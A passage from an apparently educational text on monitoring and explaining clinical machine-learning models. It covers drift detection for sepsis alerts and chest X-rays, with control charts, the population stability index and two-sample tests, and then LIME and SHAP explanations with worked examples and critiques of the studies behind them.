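| Inputs (data drift) | p(x) | More patients are in intensive care | Yes |
| Outcome rate | p(y) | Sepsis becomes more common | Indirectly, if septic and other patients each look as they did before |
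| Relation between the two (concept drift) | p(y given x) | The same fever is less often a sign of bacterial infection | Not by itself |

An outcome label is the correct answer for a case, here a confirmed diagnosis. (Naveed and colleagues' "label drift" is a shift in the model's predictions, which is something else.)

Figures from a recent sepsis model show why the second and third changes are hard to tell apart without labels. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the model detected 62% of patients with sepsis and had a false alarm rate of 12.4%, in a population where 3.3% had sepsis. About 14% of patients therefore triggered an alert, and about one alert in seven was correct.

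Suppose alerts rise to 15.7% of patients. Sepsis may have doubled to 6.6% of patients, which would raise precision to 26%. Alternatively, sepsis may be no more common, but a new virus may have pushed the false alarm rate up to 14.1%, which would lower precision to 13%. The supervisor sees the same number of alerts in both cases and needs diagnoses to tell which has happened.

If only the relation between the inputs and sepsis changed, the number of alerts would not even rise. If 100 patients a day have the same temperatures and blood values as last year, but ten of them have bacterial sepsis instead of 30, the model's inputs and outputs are the same as before. In practice, something visible often changes too. The *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, gives the example of blood tests for troponin, a protein from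 damaged heart muscle. Older tests were positive almost only after heart attacks, but newer, more sensitive ones are positive in a variety of conditions. A hospital that switched tests would probably see more positive results, which could prompt someone to check the model.

### Control charts

A control chart is a graph of one number over time, with limits calculated from a period when the process was stable:

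limits = average ± 3 × standard deviation

If the number follows a bell curve and nothing changes, a point falls outside these limits about once in 370 times.

Wong and colleagues' weekly counts are enough to draw two charts, one of daily alerts and one of the share of patients with an alert. Over the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case, daily alerts averaged 921 with a standard deviation of 42, which gives an upper limit of 1,047. The count reached 1,042 in the third week of the pandemic and passed the limit in the fourth. The share of patients with an alert averaged 9.0%, with an upper limit of 10.3%, which it passed in the second week. Michigan paused its alerts between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, so a chart of the share could have given at least a week's warning.

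That early signal would have needed interpretation. The number of alerts had fallen slightly in the second week, and the share rose because the hospitals were emptying. The committee would have seen from the chart that the patients were changing, before the nurses had more alerts to deal with. One hospital's figures would also be noisier than the total for 24, and eight weeks is a short period for setting limits.

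Engineers can chart OOD scores in the same way. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* simulated 60 days of X-rays, at 100 images a day. The method detected changes from adults' to children's chest X-rays, to X-rays of other body parts and to images from another source.

Slow drift is harder to see on a chart. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* applied a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 to patients from 2017–2019. For every 100 admissions, the model missed one more of the 11 patients with sepsis and raised seven more false alarms among the other 89. Spread over nine years, such a decline might never put a single week outside the chart's limits. If engineers also recalculate the average from recent months, the average moves with the decline and hides it.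 A fixed reference period avoids this, although seasonal illness may then cause alarms every winter.

### The population stability index

To calculate the population stability index (PSI), an engineer sorts the cases into bins, such as age bands, and compares the share in each bin before and now:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose half of the patients used to be under 65, and now 70% are. The under-65 bin contributes 0.2 × ln(1.4), or 0.067, and the older bin contributes −0.2 × ln(0.6), or 0.102, so the index is about 0.17. A common rule of thumb treats values below 0.1 as stable and values above 0.25 as a large change, so this shift would be worth investigating.

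The index measures how much the shares changed, which may have little to do with the consequences. When the share of patients with a sepsis alert rose from 9.4% to 20.5%, the index for the two bins "alert" and "no alert" was 0.10. Under the rule of thumb, that is just high enough to be worth investigating, yet nurses found the rise untenable. The index also depends on how the bins are drawn. With one bin for patients over 65 and another for everyone else, it would be zero even if every patient over 65 were replaced by one over 85.

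Small groups also inflate the index. Even without any real change, if the reference group is much larger, the index averages roughly the number of bins minus one, divided by the number of new cases. With ten bins and 50 patients a day, the average is 0.18, which is more than the index for the 70/30 split. This helps explain the almost daily false alarms that *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* found for small batches.

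### Two-sample tests

A two-sample test accounts for the number of cases. It estimates how often chance would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one if both groups came from the same population. This probability is the p-value, and engineers usually raise an alarm when it falls below 5%.

For a single measurement such as temperature, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions. If 80% of patients used to have a temperature below 38 °C and only 55% do now, the gap at that point is 0.25, which is the test statistic if no other gap is larger. With 100 patients in each group, a gap above 0.19 is significant at the 5% level, so the test raises an alarm. With 40 in each group, the gap would have to exceed 0.30, so the test would miss the same change. For categories such as diagnoses, a chi-squared test compares the counts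 with those expected if nothing had changed.

An X-ray has too many pixels for this to work well one pixel at a time, so engineers first reduce each image to a short list of numbers. They can then compare whole lists using the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = average similarity within the old group + average similarity within the new group − 2 × average similarity between the groups

If both groups come from the same population, an old image is about as similar to a new one as to another old one, and the result is close to zero. To get a p-value, the engineer shuffles the images between the groups many times and counts how often the shuffled result is at least as large as the real one.

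The numbers can also come from the model's own outputs, an approach called black-box shift detection. It suits a hospital because the model already scores every patient, but it cannot detect changes that don't affect those scores. A hospital can also train a second classifier to tell old cases from new ones. If the classifier does better than chance on cases it has not seen, the two groups differ, and a supervisor can examine the cases it most confidently calls new.

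Rabanser and colleagues compared these approaches on handwritten digits and small photographs. They altered the test sets, for example by adding noise, rotating images or removing most of one class, and counted how many of the changes each method detected.

| New images | Tests on raw pixels | Tests on the model's outputs | Classifier for old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 19% | 1% |
| 100 | 36% | 47% | 21% |
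| 1,000 | 54% | 70% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 72% | 79% | 67% |

Testing the model's outputs worked best overall, but it still missed about half of the changes with 100 images. Changes in outcome rates were especially hard to detect. When the researchers removed images of one class, the same method detected the change 7% of the time with 100 images and 70% of the time with 10,000.

Some of the detected changes were harmless. In a standard collection of handwritten digits, the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set. The difference was statistically significant, with a p-value below one in a billion, but it did not hurt the classifier's performance. Rabanser and colleagues suggest testing whether a change is harmful by getting correct answers for the cases most typical of the new group and checking the model against them. They needed correct answers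 for only one in every 100 to 1,000 cases. In Michigan, this would have meant a doctor reviewing a few dozen records of typical new patients.

### Chest X-rays during the first wave

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested such methods on a real change. They used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group near Toronto, and a classifier for 14 findings such as pneumonia. Their main detector combined the classifier's 14 outputs with a 512-number summary of each image, then used the maximum mean discrepancy to compare 500 images from one period with 500 from an earlier one. The periods were normally 30 days long, with a 30-day gap between them.

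Monitoring accuracy alone did not reveal the shift. The classifier's average AUROC stayed about level through the first wave of COVID-19, although the change in the images was obvious to radiologists. The drift detector raised a delayed alarm both when the wave arrived and when it ended.

A stable AUROC may mean that the classifier still worked on the new patients. It could correctly report the cloudy areas that COVID-19 causes in the lungs. The disease itself was not one of its 14 findings, so nobody was measuring whether the classifier recognised it. The mix of patients can also change a great deal without affecting AUROC. When Kore and colleagues looked at individual findings, performance changed more, but those figures were noisy and there were many to track.

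They also created artificial shifts by adding extra patients of one kind. With 4,000 images in each group, the detector caught the shift when extra male patients made up 40% of the new group, but with 500 images it missed the shift even at 50%. COVID-19 had triggered an alarm with only 500 images, presumably because it changed the X-rays far more. A hospital that takes 200 chest X-rays a day needs 20 days to collect 4,000. One that takes 20 a day needs more than six months, while Michigan's nurses raised the alarm in under four weeks.

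Sensitivity also varied between patient groups. The detector picked up a change in the patient mix with an extra 5% of patients aged 18 to 35, but only with an extra 30% of patients over 65. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference, and warn that a detector might protect some groups better than others.

They recommend adding drift detection to accuracy checks, mainly for cases where correct answers are slow or expensive to obtain. A drift alarm can prompt the hospital to obtain those answers. It can also show that an accuracy check is out of date. Suppose a model is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women, and the hospital checks 90 men and ten women each month because 90% of its patients are men. It will measure an error rate of about 9%. If the patients become 90% women and the hospital doesn't update the sample, the measured rate will stay at about 9% while the true rate rises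 to nearly 19%.

The labels can also drift. Finlayson and colleagues cite research showing that diagnoses of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost overnight after the United States introduced new billing codes for sepsis. A model checked against those codes would have seemed to miss many more cases, although the patients may not have changed.

A drift alarm is a reason to investigate, but it is not enough to determine what to do next. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, an October 2026 study of chest X-ray monitoring, examines which action is justified when measures of the images and of the outputs disagree.

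### Monitoring after release

Regulators increasingly expect someone to monitor AI tools in use. Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) regulates AI software that meets the legal definition of a medical device (TGA's *Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of medical device software including artificial intelligence* (2026)). Suppliers must keep checking that a device's real use matches its approved purpose, according to the law firm Allens' *Same rules, smarter tools* (2026). The TGA has also announced action against some suppliers of AI programs that write up medical consultations, after a year-long review found inadequate monitoring and other problems (The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026)).

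The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts growing emphasis on monitoring after release, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, an October 2026 review. But this covers only products the agency regulates. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care* reports that Epic's sepsis tool did not need FDA review before hospitals used it, and that no formal system tracked its performance across sites. A hospital that saw a surge in alerts had no central place to report it or to learn that others had the same problem.

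AI medical devices are often released with little evidence, which makes later monitoring more important. Lunde (2026) could link only 34 of 1,357 cleared devices to registered prospective trials (*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*). Of 950 devices the FDA had authorised by November 2024, 60 were involved in recalls, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation (American Hospital Association, *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*).

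Hospitals seem to do little of this monitoring. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians from August 2026, states that most clinical AI tools are never systematically re-evaluated and that this work is rarely funded. In November 2026, Yesil, in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, described a review of 12 deployment studies, none of which reported a formal mechanism for continuing oversight by clinicians. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors during development and testing. The article does not name the review's authors or journal, so readers cannot easily check how the review chose the studies or defined oversight. The article's headline also goes further than the finding, because a study may omit a mechanism that exists, especially if it was written soon after launch.

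*Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* examined how well prepared two AI projects in Britain's National Health Service were when they went live, and found a similar but smaller gap. Procurement and data protection were relatively complete, while monitoring plans and rules for stopping the system were less so. For Michigan's sepsis alert, a stopping rule might have required the committee to review the model after any week in which more than 10.3% of patients triggered an alert.

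## Wolves and huskies: LIME on an image classifier

Drift monitoring cannot reveal a shortcut that a classifier has used since training. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) is a feature attribution method that can expose such shortcuts. To demonstrate this, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a classifier to recognise wolves by the snow around them (*Why Should I Trust You?*, 2016).

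The classifier was trained on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the image, whatever the animal looked like.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten photographs with the classifier's outputs. Eight outputs were correct, but the classifier called a wolf without snow a husky and a husky on snow a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations, which showed the parts of each image that contributed most to the output, and answered the same questions again.

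| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

At least one student must have named the snow and still trusted the classifier, since 25 and 3 add up to more than 27.

The experiment had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the change may have come from seeing the photographs and answering the same question again. It also didn't include a good classifier, so it cannot show whether the explanations would have made students distrust one of those too.

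In another of the paper's experiments, a classifier that sorted messages from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "atheism" learned a shortcut that nobody had planted. It was right on 94% of test messages but on only 57.3% of web pages on the same subjects. LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, almost all of them about atheism. A second classifier, trained without many of these words, scored 88.6% on messages and 69.0% on web pages. People with no expertise in machine learning were good at picking the second classifier from the explanations, although the first scored higher on the test messages. However, they had two classifiers to compare, and "Posting" is easy to recognise as irrelevant to religion.

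### How LIME works

LIME needs no access to the inside of a model. It works in six steps:

1. Divide the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels. (For text, the parts are words.)
2. Make many copies of the image and hide a random selection of patches in each.
3. Run every copy through the model and record the probability it gives to the class of interest.
4. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original.
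5. Fit a linear model that predicts these probabilities from which patches are visible, using only a few patches.
6. Read off the linear model's weights. A positive weight means that showing the patch raises the probability.

In mathematical form, the explanation of an image x is the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

where

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

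Here f is the model's probability for the class, z is a masked copy, and z′ records which of its patches are visible (1) or hidden (0). L is the total squared error of g, with each error multiplied by the closeness weight π_x(z) so that copies similar to the original count most. This weight falls with the distance D between the copy and the original, and the width σ sets how quickly. Ω(g) penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero for up to K patches and to infinity for more, so the explanation can use at most K.

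Finding the best K patches exactly would take too long, so LIME selects them with the lasso, a type of regression that pushes weak weights to zero. It then calculates the selected patches' weights by least squares.

### An example with three patches

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a husky a 90% probability of being a wolf. The photograph has three patches: snow, the dog's head and some trees. Each patch can be shown or hidden, which gives eight combinations. The probabilities below are invented, and the closeness weight halves with each hidden patch.

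| Snow | Head | Trees | Probability of "wolf" | Closeness weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| visible | visible | visible | 0.90 | 1 |
| visible | visible | hidden | 0.93 | 0.5 |
| visible | hidden | visible | 0.81 | 0.5 |
| visible | hidden | hidden | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| hidden | visible | visible | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| hidden | visible | hidden | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| hidden | hidden | visible | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| hidden | hidden | hidden | 0.15 | 0.125 |

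With all eight copies and these closeness weights, each patch's weight in the linear model is the difference between two weighted averages. The average probability is 0.88 when the snow is visible and 0.25 when it is hidden, so the snow's weight is 0.63. The same calculation gives the full model:

g = 0.19 + 0.63 × snow + 0.12 × head − 0.03 × trees

For the original photograph this gives 0.91, close to the classifier's 0.90. If the user allowed only one patch (K = 1), LIME would keep the snow.

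The linear model does not fit perfectly because it has to give the head a single number, while showing the head adds 0.09 when the snow is visible and 0.18 when it is hidden. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input. They also tested LIME on simple classifiers whose important features they knew, and LIME found more than 90% of those features on average.

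### Choices that change the explanation

The user must choose how to hide a patch. Ademi and Noppel (2026) list options including solid grey or black, a blurred version of the patch and its average colour. The wolf classifier treated any light background as snow, so a white filler might not remove the snow's effect on the prediction. If covering the snow in white raised the four "snow hidden" probabilities in the example by 0.50 each, the snow's weight would fall from 0.63 to 0.13, about the same as the head's.

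The choice of patches and closeness measure also affects the explanation. Suppose the software divides the snow into a left and a right patch, and the classifier gives "wolf" a probability of 0.9 if either is visible and 0.1 if neither is. If the closeness weight halves with each hidden patch, each half of the snow gets a weight of 0.27 in the explanation. If the closeness weight instead falls to a tenth with each hidden patch, each half gets only 0.07. The explanation then depends almost entirely on copies with one patch hidden, and hiding half of the snow doesn't change the output, so the snow looks unimportant even though the output depends on it.

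Some reasons for a classification cannot be expressed as a list of visible and hidden patches. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", where the colour covers the whole image.

The last choice is how many copies of the image to use. Three patches have only eight combinations, but 20 have more than a million, and *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) allows up to 150 patches per image. LIME therefore uses a random sample of the combinations. A larger sample gives a more consistent explanation but takes longer. In 2016, explaining one output of Inception, a large image network from Google, took about ten minutes.

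### Different answers from the same image

Because the sample is random, two runs on the same image can produce different explanations. If a small sample happened to always hide the snow and the head together, LIME could not determine which of them mattered. *Green LIME* (2025) calls this instability the most frequent criticism of the method.

*Inpainting Insights* (2026) measured how consistent LIME's explanations are by explaining each of 100 images ten times with the same patches. The rankings of the ten most important patches had an average agreement of 0.889, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Two variants that fill hidden areas with realistic generated content scored 0.852 and 0.723, so more realistic filler did not make the rankings more consistent.

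Agreement between runs can also give false reassurance. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) tested LIME on 12 combinations of model and dataset for detecting attacks on computer networks. In six of them, LIME listed the same top features on every run. A version of LIME that sampled the altered records differently and repaired them had an average overlap between runs of only 0.575 in those six. In five of the 12 combinations, the change also reversed the sign of the result on a test of faithfulness, which replaces features with their average values and checks whether the output responds as the explanation predicts.

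The simplest remedy is to fix the random seed, the number that determines the sample. Every run then gives the same answer, but the answer still depends on an arbitrary sample. Averaging many runs is more informative but takes more computation. *Green LIME* instead chooses the copies using the design of experiments, a branch of statistics for selecting the most informative tests. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) surveys many other variants, including one for time series that replaces the linear model with a random forest to capture interactions between features.

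*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) requires the linear model to match the classifier exactly on the original input, where the example above was off by 0.01. LIME has no such restriction, so it should be able to fit the surrounding copies at least as well, but in 56 of 160 tasks it did no better than the best explanation that obeyed the restriction. One of the paper's methods produced such explanations in less than 0.15 seconds, even with 1,652 features.

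A supervisor can also rerun the explanation with different samples, patch boundaries and fillers for hidden patches. A region that stays important across runs is better evidence of what the classifier relies on than one that is important in only one.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Ribeiro and colleagues knew about the snow, which was easy to see in the photographs. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations also reveal shortcuts that the user does not suspect. Instead of LIME, they tested four attribution methods that produce heat maps from a network's gradients, which measure how much the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. They also tested a method that scores how much a class depends on a concept the user names, and one that finds the training images that most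 influence an output.

They planted shortcuts in hand X-rays that a network sorted into five stages of bone development. In one version, every pre-puberty image carried a hospital tag. In others, the shortcut was a striped pattern or a blurred background. They did the same with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

To confirm that a network relied on the tag, they added the tag to images that the network had not classified as pre-puberty and measured how often the output switched to pre-puberty. They considered a network reliant on the shortcut if the output switched more than 85% of the time, and normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every shortcut and class.

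They then compared heat maps using a similarity score, on which 0.2–0.4 is weak and above 0.75 is high. These are the results for the hospital tag on hand X-rays:

| Comparison | Three of the methods | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|
| Tag in the image, network relies on it: similarity to a map that marks only the tag | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag in the image, network ignores it: similarity to a map that marks only the tag | 0.46–0.56 | 0.61 |
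| No tag in the image: similarity between the maps of the two networks | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 |

The heat maps marked the tag when the network relied on it, but they also partly marked it when the network ignored it, so a user could reject a good network. With the blurred background, all four methods struggled to show the shortcut reliably.

Adebayo and colleagues take the last row as evidence that the maps give no warning when the tag is absent. The figures are less clear for three of the methods, because weak similarity means that the two networks' maps did differ. In practice, however, a user has no normal network to compare with, and a map of an image without the tag cannot point to the tag.

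The researchers also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only some of them about possible shortcuts. The median ratings were:

| Explanation shown | Normal classifier, not told | Classifier with shortcut, not told | Classifier with shortcut, told |
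|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No explanation led uninformed participants to reject the faulty classifier. Heat maps and concept scores lowered their median rating from 4 to 3, so "ineffective" is a slight overstatement, but a neutral rating might not stop anyone from deploying the system. Even among participants who knew what to look for, only concept scores brought the median below 3. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure whether explanations reveal unknown shortcuts, and argues that some explanations may be effective.

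The images people saw help reconcile the two experiments. Adebayo and colleagues advise users who suspect a visible shortcut to examine inputs that contain it and request explanations for the class it predicts. The wolf experiment met both conditions, and the classifier's two errors gave the students a further clue. If the students had seen only photographs without snow, LIME would have had no snow to highlight.

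Ribeiro and colleagues developed a partial answer, SP-LIME, which picks a small set of cases whose explanations together cover as many important features as possible. It helped people choose the better of the two text classifiers. But it relies on features that recur across cases, as words do. A patch in one photograph has no obvious counterpart in the next, and the researchers left a version for images to later work.

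Once someone suspects a shortcut, they can test for it more directly than with attribution. A hospital worried about the name printed on its scans could add the name to other scans and see whether the outputs change. Adebayo and colleagues did this to confirm that their networks relied on the tag. Attribution is most useful before that, for suggesting which shortcuts to test.

### Explaining why a monitor raised an alarm

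A supervisor who learns only that a record is "unusual" still has to find out what is unusual about it. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) presents WAND, an anomaly detector that provides its own explanations. It looks for combinations of features (directions in the data) in which a record stands out. This matters when each value is ordinary alone but the combination is not, such as an adult's height with a toddler's weight.

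The paper compared WAND's two types of explanation with LIME and SHAP on the same WAND scores. In artificial data with 50 to 200 features, of which three or six were abnormal, WAND's explanations distinguished the abnormal features from the rest with an AUROC of 98–99%. SHAP reached 89% and LIME 59%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. On 33 real datasets, average faithfulness scores were 0.63 and 0.59 for WAND's two types of explanation, 0.52 for SHAP and 0.34 for LIME.

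WAND had an advantage in this comparison because its explanations come from the detector that produced the scores, while LIME has to estimate the detector's behaviour from outside. LIME can still be used on a monitor whose maker reveals only its outputs. With so many features, though, its list of reasons could lead the supervisor to check the wrong features.

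## Low-oxygen warnings in surgery: SHAP explanations

Unlike LIME, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) takes the difference between one output and the average output and divides it among the input's features. An early medical use was Prescience, a system that warns anaesthetists of hypoxaemia (low blood oxygen), which can damage the heart and brain. Operating-theatre monitors measure blood oxygen continuously but show a drop only once it has happened.

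In *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (2017), Lundberg, Nair and colleagues describe how they built and tested Prescience using records of 53,126 operations at two Seattle hospitals. One of its models estimates, before surgery starts, the risk of low blood oxygen during the operation. A second estimates, minute by minute, the risk that blood oxygen will fall to 92% or lower within five minutes. They trained this second model on about eight million moments during operations, using 3,905 features, including drug doses, ventilator readings and notes. Both models add together the outputs of many small decision trees.

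The display gives the odds of hypoxaemia relative to the typical odds, and the factors behind them. In one example, the odds are 2.4 times the typical level:

| Factor | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|
| High body mass index | × 1.9 |
| Low tidal volume (little air in each breath) | × 1.4 |
| Normal pulse | × 0.75 |
| Everything else | × 1.2 |

An anaesthetist can't change the patient's weight during the operation but can often increase the tidal volume, so the explanation may suggest what to do. However, the explanation describes the model, not the effect of a treatment. For example, the predicted risk rises at high oxygen settings, and Lundberg and colleagues suggest this may be because anaesthetists give more oxygen to patients who are already in danger. If so, turning the oxygen down would lower the predicted risk but harm the patient.

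A low score can also be misread, because the model learned from patients whose anaesthetists were already intervening. It predicts the risk of low oxygen under normal care, not the risk if nobody acts.

Averaged over many patients, the attributions also showed that the model used before surgery relied heavily on which hospital the patient was in. One of the two hospitals is a major trauma centre, whose patients are more prone to hypoxaemia. Knowing the hospital therefore helps predict hypoxaemia in this data, but it wouldn't help at a third hospital. The hospital had almost no influence on the model used during surgery, presumably because the readings from each patient already contained the relevant information.

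### The test with anaesthetists

Five anaesthetists estimated the risk in recorded cases that the researchers had kept out of the training data. Lundberg and colleagues divided the cases into two sets. Three anaesthetists had help from Prescience on the first set only, and the other two on the second set only, so nobody judged the same case twice. These are the AUROC values:

| Task | Cases | Anaesthetists alone | Anaesthetists with Prescience | Prescience alone |
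|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before surgery: any hypoxaemia during the operation | 198 | 60% | 76% | 83% |
| During surgery: hypoxaemia in the next five minutes | 523 | 66% | 78% | 81% |

The improvement is large, but the participants appear to have been co-authors of the study, who may have been unusually willing to trust the system. Hypoxaemia was also more common than in a normal day's work, occurring in about half of the patients in the first task and after about a third of the moments in the second. According to the University of Washington (2018), the researchers chose hard cases for the second task, in which blood oxygen was stable for ten minutes before it fell. They also left out borderline outcomes, keeping only cases where oxygen either dropped from at least 95% to 92% or lower, or stayed at 95% or above.

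Lundberg and colleagues estimate that if anaesthetists now anticipate 15% of low-oxygen episodes, they could anticipate 30% with Prescience, or 2.4 million more a year in the United States. In its announcement, the university writes of both anticipating and preventing that many episodes, but the experiment measured only prediction. The university also acknowledges there that Prescience was not yet ready for operating theatres.

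### Did the explanations help?

The design can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the risk score, because participants saw either both or neither. The score alone could account for the whole improvement. An anaesthetist who copied the score and ignored the explanation would have had an AUROC of 83% on the first task and 81% on the second, better than participants achieved with both. Lundberg and colleagues report that when anaesthetists departed from the system's estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right. The explanations evidently did not let them reliably recognise the system's errors, although they may have persuaded them to take the score seriously. A third condition, with the score but no explanation, would have tested this.

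Later studies have the same gap. *Intraoperative prediction of postanaesthesia care unit hypotension* (Palla, Hyland and colleagues, 2022) tested a model that predicts low blood pressure in the recovery room. Nine anaesthetists who were not investigators each judged 192 cases, first alone and then with the model's score and its five most influential factors. Their AUROC rose from 67% to 74%, while the model's was 82%. In questionnaires and interviews, they said they doubted the model when its prediction and factors did not fit their clinical judgement. A supervisor should do this if their clinical judgement is sound, but the study did not measure whether the doubts were justified.

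*Effect of machine learning models on clinician prediction of postoperative complications* (2024) reports a larger trial in which 89 clinicians, who monitored live operations remotely, assessed 5,071 patients, with a model's predictions shown or withheld at random. *Protocol for the perioperative outcome risk assessment with computer learning enhancement* (Fritz, King and colleagues, 2022) describes the display, which showed each probability with a list of the most important features and their Shapley values.

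| Outcome | Clinicians without the model | Clinicians with the model | 95% confidence interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days | 78.0% | 79.3% | −7.0 to +9.7 points |
| Kidney injury within seven days | 68.8% | 73.4% | −0.3 to +9.1 points |

Neither improvement in AUROC was statistically significant, though the trial does not rule out a useful one. Clinicians' estimates agreed more closely with the model's when they saw the display. The model had scored about 90% for both outcomes on earlier patients, so moving towards its estimates should have improved theirs. The model may have done worse on the trial's patients, or the five-step scale clinicians used for their estimates may have been too coarse to show the benefit.

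*Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, a review by Wang, Song and Wang (August 2026), reports that no prospective trial has compared AI with explanations to AI alone on outcomes around surgery. Studies of what clinicians like cannot show whether explanations improve those outcomes. Heart specialists and other staff interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* strongly supported SHAP charts, often because the charts matched their experience, but one interviewee admitted not knowing what a SHAP value is.

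### How Shapley values divide a risk

Suppose a model puts the risk of hypoxaemia at 2% when neither of two factors is known. It gives 5% if only factor A is known, 4% if only factor B is known and 12% if both are. Together the factors add ten percentage points, which SHAP divides between them.

The contribution of A depends on the order in which the factors become known. If A comes first, it raises the risk from 2% to 5%, or three points. If it comes second, it raises the risk from 4% to 12%, or eight points. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

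A: (3 + 8) / 2 = 5.5 points

B: (2 + 7) / 2 = 4.5 points

For a set F of M features, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The first bracket is the weight for each set, equal to the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, both weights are one half. The second bracket is the change in expected output when feature i is added to S.

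Lundberg and colleagues list four properties that single out this rule:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the whole difference, here 5.5 + 4.5 = 10.
- Symmetry: two features that always add the same amount get the same value.
- Null effects: a feature that never adds anything gets zero.
- Linearity: if a model is the sum of two others, each feature's value is the sum of its values in those two.

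The example also shows why only one division satisfies all four properties. Of the ten points, A adds three alone, B adds two alone, and five appear only when both are known. The null-effects property requires that A receive its three points and B its two. Symmetry requires splitting the other five equally. Linearity allows the parts to be added, so A gets 3 + 2.5 = 5.5 and B gets 2 + 2.5 = 4.5.

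Prescience applies the same rule to the logarithm of the odds, so its display shows factors that multiply the odds. In the example, A would multiply the odds by about 2.9 and B by 2.3, together turning odds of 2 to 98 into 12 to 88.

### Making the calculation feasible

The formula needs the model's output for every set of known features. With 20 features, there are more than a million such sets, and with Prescience's 3,905 features, the number of sets has 1,176 digits.

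Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, show that a version of LIME can estimate Shapley values. Their method, Kernel SHAP, follows LIME's steps but changes how much each selection of features counts. Instead of using a closeness measure that the user chooses, it gives a selection with s of the M features known the weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ]

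where C(M, s) is the number of different selections of that size. The weight is infinite when no features or all features are known, which forces the explanation to match the model's output in both cases. Very small and very large selections count most. With 15 features, a selection of one counts about 1,700 times as much as a selection of seven, because it shows more clearly what a single feature does.

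In the example with A and B, the infinite weights require a starting value of 2 and contributions that add up to 10. The other two selections have equal weights, so the regression minimises

(3 − a)² + (2 − b)², with a + b = 10

and the solution is a = 5.5 and b = 4.5, the same as before. With many features, Kernel SHAP uses only a sample of the selections, so its answers are estimates that can vary between runs. In Lundberg and Lee's tests, it needed fewer runs of the model than earlier sampling methods for the same accuracy.

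*Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) describes Tree SHAP, a later extension of SHAP that uses the structure of models built from decision trees. Prescience's model for use during surgery has 1,242 trees, each with at most six yes-or-no tests on the path from its top to any endpoint. At most six features therefore determine whether a patient reaches a given endpoint, and these have at most 64 possible selections. Because of the linearity property, software can calculate the values for each tree separately and add them up. Tree SHAP doesn't have to list the selections, because it tracks how many there are of each size as it moves down the tree. The answer is exact, given a rule for handling unknown features.

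Prescience itself used sampling. To save time, Lundberg and colleagues grouped related features, such as several averages of the same reading, and represented the whole dataset by 20 typical patients. The calculation took less than five seconds. They checked the results by replacing one factor at a time with values from other patients and measuring how the output changed. The attributions accounted for 92% of the variation in these changes for exhaled carbon dioxide and 81% for the oxygen setting. This supports the calculation, although the check ignored interactions between factors.

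### What it means not to know a feature

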